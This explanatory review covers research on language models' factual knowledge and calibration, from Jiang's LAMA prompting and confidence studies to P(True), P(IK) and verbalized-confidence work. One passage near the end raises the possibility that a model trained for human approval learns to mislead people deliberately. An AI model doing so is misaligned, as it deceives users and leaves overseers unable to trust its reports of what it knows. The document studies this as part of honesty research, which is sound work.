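# Zhengbao Jiang's work on what language models know, and its use in research on honesty

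## Jiang's two questions, 2019 to 2021: what models know, and when they know it

Zhengbao Jiang is a computer scientist who worked on language models and factual knowledge as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. His speaker profile on Underline, a site for conference talks, names Graham Neubig as his adviser. Between 2019 and 2021, Jiang, Neubig and co-authors wrote two studies with almost the same title. In one, they studied how to find out what a language model knows, and in the other, how to tell when it knows the answer to a given question. Researchers working on honesty in AI systems face both questions, because a system that should admit ignorance needs some signal of what it does and does not know.

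A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the surrounding text. The answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and then gives "York" 0.8, the answer "New York" has a probability of 0.4. This measures how likely the words are as text, so a false answer can have a high probability because the phrase is common, and unusual wording can lower the probability of a true one.

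### Prompts and the lower bound

The first study built on a test named LAMA. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to measure how many facts a model has picked up in training. A fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. For each relation, the researchers wrote one template sentence with a blank for the object. The model gets credit if it ranks the recorded object above every other word in a fixed vocabulary. The largest part of the test covers 41 relations and about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers tried it on BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks. The smaller BERT-base got 31.1% right, and BERT-large got 32.3%.

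Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates gave better or worse results for some relations, and concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what a model knows. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), joint first authors Jiang and Frank Xu and their colleagues tried to raise that bound. They argued that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence quite unlike the experimenter's template, so a wrong answer to one prompt does not show that the model lacks the fact. For example, given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first, with a probability of about 0.35, and Microsoft second, with 0.11. When the prompt was "DirectX is created by", Microsoft ranked first.

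The team generated new prompts by mining Wikipedia and by back-translation. For mining, they searched for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words in between, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". When the key words were elsewhere, as in "The capital of France is Paris", they used a grammatical parser to pick out the phrase that links the two names. For back-translation, they used a translation system to turn an existing prompt into German and back into English, which produced paraphrases such as "x adjoins y" for "x shares a border with y".

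The simplest way to use the results is to keep the one prompt per relation that does best on a separate training set of facts. The team also combined prompts into a weighted ensemble, which scores each possible object $y$ for a subject $x$ as

$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th prompt and the weights $w_i$, fitted on the training facts, add up to 1. Working with logarithms penalizes any object that a heavily weighted prompt makes very unlikely.

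BERT-base's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 34.1% with the best single prompts and to 39.6% with the ensemble. BERT-large's rose from 32.3% to 39.4% and 43.9%, respectively. At least one prompt recovered the right object for 52.6% of facts with BERT-base and 56.1% with BERT-large. Nobody could choose prompts this way in practice, since it requires knowing which prompt gives the right answer, but it shows how much the results depended on wording. Changing "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points.

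The largest gain, 60 points, came on religion, where "x who converted to y" replaced "x is affiliated with the y religion". Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, traced the problem to the old template, which calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic", while LAMA records the noun "Islam". The lower-bound argument clearly holds here, because the template had failed and the low score was weak evidence of what BERT knew about religions. Adolphs and colleagues also found that with ten worked examples of the relation placed before the question, BERT-large reached 44.8%, slightly above Jiang's ensemble, using one query where the ensemble used up to 40.

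A prompt can also score higher without drawing out more knowledge, because some answers in LAMA are much more common than others. More than half of the people in the native-language relation speak French, so a prompt that always elicits "French" does well there whatever the model knows about them. Guessing the most common object for every relation scores 22.0%. Jiang and colleagues therefore also reported an average over distinct objects, on which the same guessing scores 2.2%. By that measure, their best ensemble raised BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 on the ordinary measure.

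Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, argued further that a researcher who selects or tunes prompts on known facts may be putting information about the answers into the prompts. Jiang's team had kept the test facts out of the training set, but the two sets share regularities. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on separate Wikidata facts without a language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right. It had learned, for example, that the maker of the BMW M Coupe is BMW.

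Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact was easy if this classifier, or a BERT stripped of some or all of its pre-training, could predict it after training on examples. On the easy facts, hand-written prompts scored 41.5% and Jiang's best single prompts scored 47.0%. On the hard facts, the scores were 24.3% and 25.6%. Most of the improvement was therefore on facts that could be guessed from training examples. The comparison covers only single prompts, and the ensemble had more room to learn from its examples because it fitted dozens of weights for each relation. However, Jiang's prompts led the model to default to the most common answer less often than prompts from later, more powerful search methods did.

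Some of the mined prompts do not express the relation they are meant to test. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) looked at prompts about where people worked. With BERT-large, the hand-written "x used to work in y" scored 11.01% and the mined "x was born in y" scored 40.25%. When they blanked out the subject as well, the mined prompt produced a distribution of places close to that of the answers in LAMA. For citizenship, the mined "x returned to y" scored 43.58% and "x is y citizen" scored zero. That case is less clear, because "x is y citizen" calls for "French" when LAMA's answer is "France", the same fault as in the religion template.

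Uneven answers were a problem for hand-written prompts too. When Cao and colleagues built a version of the test with evenly spread answers, BERT-large's score with the original templates fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. Despite these objections, a failed prompt is still poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, as Jiang argued. But a successful prompt is weaker evidence of knowledge than the phrase "lower bound" suggests, especially when the prompt was fitted to similar facts.

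### Answer probability as confidence

An overall score of 31% or 40% is little help in judging a single answer. Petroni and colleagues had observed in passing that BERT was often right when it gave its answer a high probability. Jiang, Araki and colleagues examined this link between probability and correctness in the second study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), which a journal published in 2021. They did so because developers who want to use language models in fields such as health care and finance, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, need to know how far to trust each answer.

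They wanted calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

Raw answer probability is a poor measure of confidence, since a long answer multiplies many numbers below 1 and ends up small whether or not it is true. Jiang's team therefore worked with questions that come with a set of candidate answers. These were multiple-choice questions and extractive ones, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage and the candidates are the five most promising phrases. For a question $X$ with candidate set $C$, the confidence in answer $Y$ is its share of the total:

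$$P_N(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in C} P(Y' \mid X)}$$

If two candidates have answer probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001, the first gets a confidence of 0.8. Confidence is relative to the other candidates, so it can be high even when the model assigns every candidate a low probability. The team left out free-form questions, where the answer can be any text, because a correct answer can be paraphrased and they found it hard to judge which outputs were right.

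To measure calibration they used expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}$ is their accuracy, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 70% of those are right. The other forty have a confidence of 0.55, and 55% of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15.

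The main experiments used T5, an open Google model with 3 billion parameters, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. UnifiedQA was accurate for its time but badly overconfident, with most confidences close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it assigned a confidence of 1.00 to respiration and 0.00 to photosynthesis.

On the multiple-choice test sets, UnifiedQA was right 76.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.095. That ECE looks low partly because the team counted every candidate, including the ones the model rejected. For example, a model that puts all its confidence in one of four options and is right 77% of the time has an ECE of 0.23 over its chosen answers. Over all four options, its ECE is only about 0.115, because the rejected options have a confidence of 0 and few of them are right. Comparing Jiang's figures with later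 ones therefore requires checking which method each study used.

### Remedies and results

Some of the remedies retrain the model. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct text without considering the alternatives. Softmax fine-tuning raises the correct candidate's share $P_N$. Margin fine-tuning penalizes the model only when the log probability of the correct candidate does not exceed that of a wrong one by a set amount, so there is no pressure to widen the gap beyond that amount.

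Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had introduced for calibrating classifiers, adjusts a model's probabilities with one fitted number, the temperature $\tau$, without changing the model itself. In Jiang's setting, it raises each candidate answer's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and normalizes again. With $\tau = 2$, confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, but the top answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. The team also trained decision trees to predict whether an answer was correct from the confidence, the spread of probability over the candidates, how unlikely the question's text was under the model, and the lengths of the question and answer.

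Two further methods change the text. One, taken directly from the first study, paraphrases each candidate answer by back-translation and adds up the probabilities of the different wordings. In a question about a character's attitude, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. The other method retrieves the most relevant Wikipedia article and appends its opening sentences to the question.

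The team fitted the remedies on one group of datasets and tested them on others, including a much harder multiple-choice test by Hendrycks and colleagues, now known as MMLU. The table gives the ECE at each stage. "Full combination" means temperature scaling, paraphrases and retrieved text together. For multiple-choice questions, the last two rows start from the model with margin fine-tuning. For extractive questions, they start from the original UnifiedQA.

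| | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, MMLU | 3B, extractive | 11B, multiple choice | 11B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.175 |
| Margin fine-tuning | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Full combination | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.085 |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by more than half on the multiple-choice sets and by almost two thirds on MMLU. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling produced most of the reduction. Paraphrases and retrieved text didn't reduce ECE further on MMLU, and the full combination of methods lowered accuracy by about two points on the multiple-choice sets. Calibration hardly improved on extractive questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that phrases picked automatically from a passage are harder to calibrate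 than options written by a person, and they found that the model's confidence was much more spread out over the extracted phrases.

Temperature scaling also overcorrected the model's confidence, as the temperature fitted on the training datasets, 1.35, made the model underconfident on the multiple-choice test sets. As a check, the team fitted the temperature on the test sets themselves and got 1.13, which made confidence match accuracy almost exactly. A single temperature can therefore correct a model's overconfidence very well, provided that someone has labelled answers to the same kind of question, which a developer facing new kinds of question does not have.

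The 11-billion-parameter model was more accurate and better calibrated than the smaller one from the start. In image recognition, by contrast, Guo and colleagues had found that deeper and wider networks made fewer errors but had a higher ECE. Jiang's team reasoned that language models train on so much text that the dataset is no longer the bottleneck, so extra size helps them model the text better. Two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend, but in 2022 other researchers found that large base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

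### What a low calibration error can hide

In the worked example above, 64 of the 100 answers were right. If the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.64, its ECE would have dropped from 0.15 to zero, but a user could not have used the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration does not guarantee this ability, which is called discrimination. Si, Min and colleagues (2022) base their objection to ECE on this gap in *Re-Examining Calibration*, and they list Jiang's second study among the works that rely on the measure.

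They tested a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and extracts answers from them. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on a development set, produced an ECE of 0.020, better than the 0.047 from temperature scaling. On one dataset, temperature scaling put all confidences between 0.1 and 0.5. Right and wrong answers therefore fell into the same confidence groups, where overconfidence in the wrong answers cancelled underconfidence in the right ones.

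Si and colleagues proposed MacroCE, a measure that doesn't group answers by confidence. It is the mean of two averages: how far confidence falls short of 1 on right answers, and how high confidence is on wrong answers. A system that gives every answer the same confidence $c$ scores $\frac{1}{2}[(1-c) + c] = 0.5$, so changing $c$ can't improve its score. On the same system, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.304 to 0.047 but lowered MacroCE only from 0.445 to 0.425.

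A small human experiment partly supports the objection. Twenty annotators, five in each condition, judged whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with raw confidence, 0.54 after temperature scaling, and 0.58 with the team's own method, which counts an answer as reliable only if the model gave it consistently during training. That method helped annotators most even though its ECE was 0.331, about seven times that of temperature scaling. Temperature scaling also helped, so the improvement it brings is not only an artefact of ECE. MacroCE is also biased, since it favours confidence near 0 or 1, and Si and colleagues accept that some uses call for intermediate values.

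In Jiang's setting, a model that gives 0.25 to each of four options has an ECE of zero, because one option in four is right. A very high temperature brings any model close to that state. Jiang's team chose the temperature that maximized the likelihood of the correct answers, not the one that minimized ECE, which gave them some protection against this problem. But they reported only accuracy and ECE as measures of performance, and neither shows whether UnifiedQA assigned higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

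## 2022: asking models whether their own answers are right

Jiang's team wanted to know how far users could rely on a model's answers. Two papers returned to this problem in 2022, with honesty as a further aim. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence along with its answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues asked Anthropic's models to judge their own answers, and trained them to predict which questions they could answer.

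### Confidence stated in words

Lin and colleagues discuss Jiang's calibration study in two places. Their introduction cites it, along with Guo's work on classifiers, as an example of research that derives confidence from a model's probabilities. They then argue that for a model like GPT-3 these probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, while users need to know how uncertain the model is about the claim. A person who says a vaccine will probably work, for example, is expressing confidence in the vaccine, not in a particular sentence about it. If a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even when the model gives the claim itself a high one.

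Jiang's team had partly dealt with this problem by adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases. In their review of related work, Lin and colleagues accept that this improves calibration, but object that it takes extra computation and fails when a question has more correct answers than anyone can list.

Their alternative is verbalized confidence, which the model writes as a number or a word, such as "Confidence: 61%". This works for any system that produces text, even one that gives no usable probabilities, and a user can ask for it without technical knowledge.

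To test the idea, they built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task of varying difficulty. GPT-3 was better than most people at some subjects and much worse at arithmetic, so it could not do well on this test by copying how confident people sound. For fine-tuning, the researchers prepared about 10,000 addition and subtraction items, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 19% of one type right, they labeled every item of that type 19%, including the easy ones. They stopped training after about 2,700 items, because after that the model kept getting closer to these averages without getting better at predicting whether individual answers were right.

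They then tested the model on two other kinds of question. The multi-answer set has items such as "Name any prime number below 208", which GPT-3 found much easier than the training items: its median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21%. The multiply-divide set was harder than the training items, and each question has one correct answer. The main measure was mean squared error, also called the Brier score:

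$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum. Unlike ECE, this score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. The table gives it as a percentage, along with a calibration error that works like ECE but puts the same number of answers in each group. Lower is better for both.

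| Source of confidence | Multi-answer, MSE | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, MSE | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized number, after fine-tuning | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability, normalized | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, with fine-tuning | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| One fixed confidence, chosen on the training set | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

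Verbalized confidence was clearly the best method on the multi-answer questions, but its score of 22.0 was only modestly better than the 25.0 that a method would get on any test by giving every answer a confidence of 50%. On multiplication and division, it had the worst score of the four methods on both measures.

The experiment also doesn't test the argument about wording, because the answers are whole numbers, which can be written in only a few ways. Answer probability did badly on the multi-answer set because it was split among several correct answers. If a model gives ten different primes a probability of 0.1 each, it is sure to be right, but the probability of whichever prime it names is only 0.1. The result therefore supports the objection about questions with many correct answers. On questions with only one correct answer, answer probability worked better than stated confidence.

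The advantage also depended on the training data. When the researchers trained the model on multiplication and division instead, verbalized numbers scored 36.3 on the multi-answer set, barely better than the 37.4 for answer probability. That training set contained few confidences above 50%, and most multi-answer questions required one.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned that some sums look hard. They fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format, which scored 29.7 on the multi-answer set and 17.7 on multiplication and division. GPT-3 scored 29.0 and 12.7 when it expressed its confidence in five categories instead of numbers, so surface cues could explain much of its performance on the first set but not on the second. GPT-3 was also almost as well calibrated with 50 worked examples in its prompt as it was after fine-tuning.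 The researchers took this as tentative evidence that the model already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that fine-tuning trained it to express them.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) later tested the point about wording more directly in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics questions, as long as they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Calibration was similar whether the models answered in a word or a full sentence.

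A base model's probabilities therefore contain information about its uncertainty over claims, and adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same claim recovers it. The method resembles Jiang's pooling of paraphrases, but it would not solve the problem with prime numbers, because 7 and 11 are different answers rather than two wordings of the same one.

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability elsewhere, so training should remove such mismatches. This requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation. The researchers proved parts of this explanation and supported the rest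 with experiments.

### Lettered options and P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They cite Jiang's calibration study once, along with a 2020 study by Desai and Durrett, for the finding that a model's predictions typically need adjusting before they are well calibrated. They describe the paper by Lin and colleagues and an earlier one on chatbots as closer to their own.

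In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues asked Facebook's BlenderBot trivia questions. It answered 29% of them in a confident tone, and only 14% of those answers were right. The team trained a classifier on the chatbot's internal activity to predict whether an answer was right, then used the prediction to control how much doubt the chatbot expressed. They cite Jiang's study for the finding that T5 was poorly calibrated on question answering.

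Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions. They labeled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and scored only the probability of each letter. They tried formats like this because *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's model Gopher, had reported promising results on MMLU. Scoring letters avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which would both be "(B)".

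In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, BIG-Bench (a large collection of tests by many research groups), and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods). Calibration improved with model size, and improved again when the prompt contained five worked examples.

A model can do well on such questions just by comparing the options with one another. The team replaced the last option with "none of the above" so that the model had to judge whether any of the others was correct. Accuracy and calibration both fell considerably. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and worked examples did not fix this. Jiang's confidence scores are also limited in that they only compare the options with one another.

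The team then had the model judge one answer at a time. The model first answered a question in its own words. The researchers then showed it the question with that proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". The researchers tried this method on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short programs and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage.

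Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%, although the largest model still gave noticeably higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonably good. The examples helped calibration more than discrimination, so they seem to have improved the model's use of the probability scale more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The team could see this difference because they reported both AUROC, which measures discrimination, and ECE, which measures calibration.

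Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble catching its own mistakes because they are close to what it treats as plausible.

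### From an "emphatic no" to "mostly"

Jiang and colleagues asked whether language models' probabilities were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". A year or two later, Kadavath and colleagues gave a more positive answer in a paper titled "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know". Three differences between the studies probably explain much of the change.

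The first possible explanation is that the models differed. Kadavath's largest model had 52 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as Jiang's largest, and had been trained only to predict text, whereas Jiang's UnifiedQA was T5 with further training. Further training can harm calibration. In a brief test, Kadavath's team found that models tuned with RLHF were poorly calibrated until the team adjusted the temperature. But further training can't be the whole explanation, because T5 without it had an ECE of 0.231 on the multiple-choice sets, even higher than UnifiedQA's.

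Kadavath's team also put worked examples in many of their prompts, while Jiang's prompts had none. This difference probably matters more for P(True) than for multiple-choice questions, where Kadavath's models were usually well calibrated without examples.

Both teams showed their models lettered options, but Jiang's team scored the full text of each answer, such as "photosynthesis", while Kadavath's team scored the letter. Kadavath's team also tried a format similar to Jiang's, the BIG-Bench default, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the chosen answer. Calibration was worse than with letters.

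These comparisons show that size, examples and format all affected calibration in Kadavath's models. No experiment measured how much each contributed to the difference between the two studies, because neither team ran the other's models or used the other's full procedure.

The two papers also compute ECE differently. Kadavath's team used ten groups with equal numbers of answers, while Jiang's team divided the confidence scale into equal intervals. Kadavath's team also counted only the model's top answer to each question, which gives a higher ECE than counting every candidate, as Jiang's team did. That choice does not explain why the Kadavath team's models look better, but it means the figures cannot be compared directly.

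In both studies, larger models were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend in base models that answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when the researchers grouped answers by meaning. The benefit of size may therefore depend on how researchers measure confidence. For instance, a small model may have more trouble with the lettered format than with the question.

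### Predicting success before answering: P(IK)

P(True) requires a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a model to estimate from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". Mielke and colleagues had already found that they could predict a chatbot's correctness well from the question alone.

To make training data, the team had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in its word choice. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then added an output head, a small component that turns the model's internal activity at the end of the question into a probability, and trained it together with the rest of the model. They had also tried asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments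 and set it aside.

The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) separated the questions the model usually got right from the others. The last column gives results after training on the tasks in the first four rows. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was new to the model in both cases.

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
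| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (missing words) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but hardly at all to LAMBADA. Calibration carried over less well than discrimination. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low P(IK) scores to nearly every question, including those it could answer. A developer who wants reliable scores on a new kind of question would therefore need training data of that kind, much as Jiang's team needed labelled answers to find the right temperature.

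P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, although the training questions came without supporting material. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%. Across TriviaQA, short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find. On mathematics problems, misleading hints also raised P(IK), but less than correct ones did.

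Kadavath's team showed that models' confidence went up when the answer was available. This resembles the finding by Jiang's team that adding retrieved Wikipedia text to multiple-choice questions slightly reduced calibration error. However, calibration error measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, not whether confidence rises.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. They then looked at the 650 trivia questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

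Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions that only it could answer and 0.408 to those that only B could. Model B gave an average of 0.477 to its own questions and 0.409 to A's. If P(IK) measured difficulty alone, both models should have given higher values to the same set of questions. Instead, each gave higher values to its own, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. But the gaps are only about six percentage points.

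In a further test, the team trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's, with mixed results. Model B was better than A at predicting B's successes, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

Later studies with instruction-tuned models also found little self-knowledge. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained large models to predict success on MMLU from the question alone, a more general version of P(IK). Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 78.2% on the same task. The researchers concluded that models have little or no special access to their own correctness. Accuracy is a weak measure here because Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done about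 as well.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models in their study agreed on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier that reads one model's internal activity can predict another model's success fairly well. Like Kadavath's team, they looked separately at questions where only one of two models was right.

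On those questions, classifiers trained on a model's own activity beat classifiers trained on another model's activity in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the distance between the other classifier's score and a perfect one. There was no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends partly on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure. Their results are consistent with the small gaps Kadavath found on trivia.

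Even a real advantage does not show that a model examines its own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both 2022 papers as evidence that models can learn the limits of their knowledge to some extent. It then describes a case study of how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The model appears to use separate circuits for this, so it can answer questions about its knowledge without inspecting its own activity.

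### Two definitions of honesty

Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can "communicate everything it represents internally in natural language" and does not misrepresent any of its internal states. By this definition, a model that faithfully reports a mistaken belief is honest. They value honesty for safety because an honest model with a misinformed or malign internal state could report it, and people could act on the warning.

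They acknowledge that good calibration does not establish honesty in this sense, because a model could imitate a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They consider this unlikely if a model stays well calibrated on varied questions. Their training method leaves the possibility open, though, because the confidence labels came from GPT-3's measured accuracy and not from its internal state. The training therefore rewarded confidence that matched results, whether or not it faithfully reported that internal state.

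Kadavath and colleagues use honesty as an umbrella term for five overlapping ideas. Truthfulness means giving accurate information, so even a sincere mistake counts against a model. Calibration has its usual meaning. Self-knowledge means that a model knows what it knows and can predict its own behaviour. Explainability means revealing its reasoning completely and faithfully, and non-deceptiveness means not learning to lie.

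Their experiments deal with the first three. The team point out that base models learn by imitating human writing, so their tests can't distinguish a model that tracks the truth from one that tracks what people say. They also say that they do not address deception. A system trained to win human approval might learn to mislead people on purpose, and its reports about its own answers would then no longer reliably show what it knows.

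## From 2023: confidence in instruction-tuned models

Kadavath's main results were for base models, but the chatbots that most people use are instruction-tuned, often with RLHF. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested an RLHF assistant that Anthropic had trained from the same base models to be helpful and harmless. The assistant was poorly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different evaluations.

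### Why reinforcement learning distorts probabilities

Suppose a model can't tell a certain group of questions apart, and that answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. A base model learns to predict text, and it predicts best on average by giving A a probability of exactly 0.7. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers the model produces. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, a model that answers A with probability $p$ has an average reward of

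$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest when $p = 1$, so the model does best by always answering A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

A temperature of 2 can undo training that sharpens probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.1, but no temperature can change probabilities that training has pushed to 1 and 0. Kadavath's team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

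Nakkiran and colleagues tested which stage of instruction tuning makes models miscalibrated. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The first was the base model, and the second had also learned to predict example responses, the same kind of training that base models receive. The third had then gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With sampled answers grouped by meaning, as before, the third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. Direct preference optimization isn't strictly reinforcement learning, so the problem seems to come from training on preferences more generally. The team also tested instruction-tuned models from several other families and found that many were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

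### Asking the model for a number

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared ways of getting a confidence score from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They did not train the models to state confidence.

The researchers did not have access to most of these models' token probabilities, so they estimated them by sampling. They drew ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. They estimated P(True) similarly, by repeatedly asking the model whether a proposed answer was true. For the other methods, which used verbalized confidence, they sometimes asked for one guess and a probability, and sometimes for two or four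 guesses with a probability for each, keeping the guess with the highest. In another version, the model chose a phrase such as "Likely", and the researchers converted each phrase to a number by measuring how often answers given with it were right on a separate set of questions.

The table gives ChatGPT's ECE. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as using squared gaps, so these figures are not directly comparable with Jiang's.

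| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrases, converted using labelled questions | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

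The confidence that models stated was clearly better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling their answers, and asking for several guesses usually helped further. The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But ChatGPT remained badly calibrated on TruthfulQA unless the researchers had labelled questions they could use to convert its phrases, such as "likely", into probabilities.

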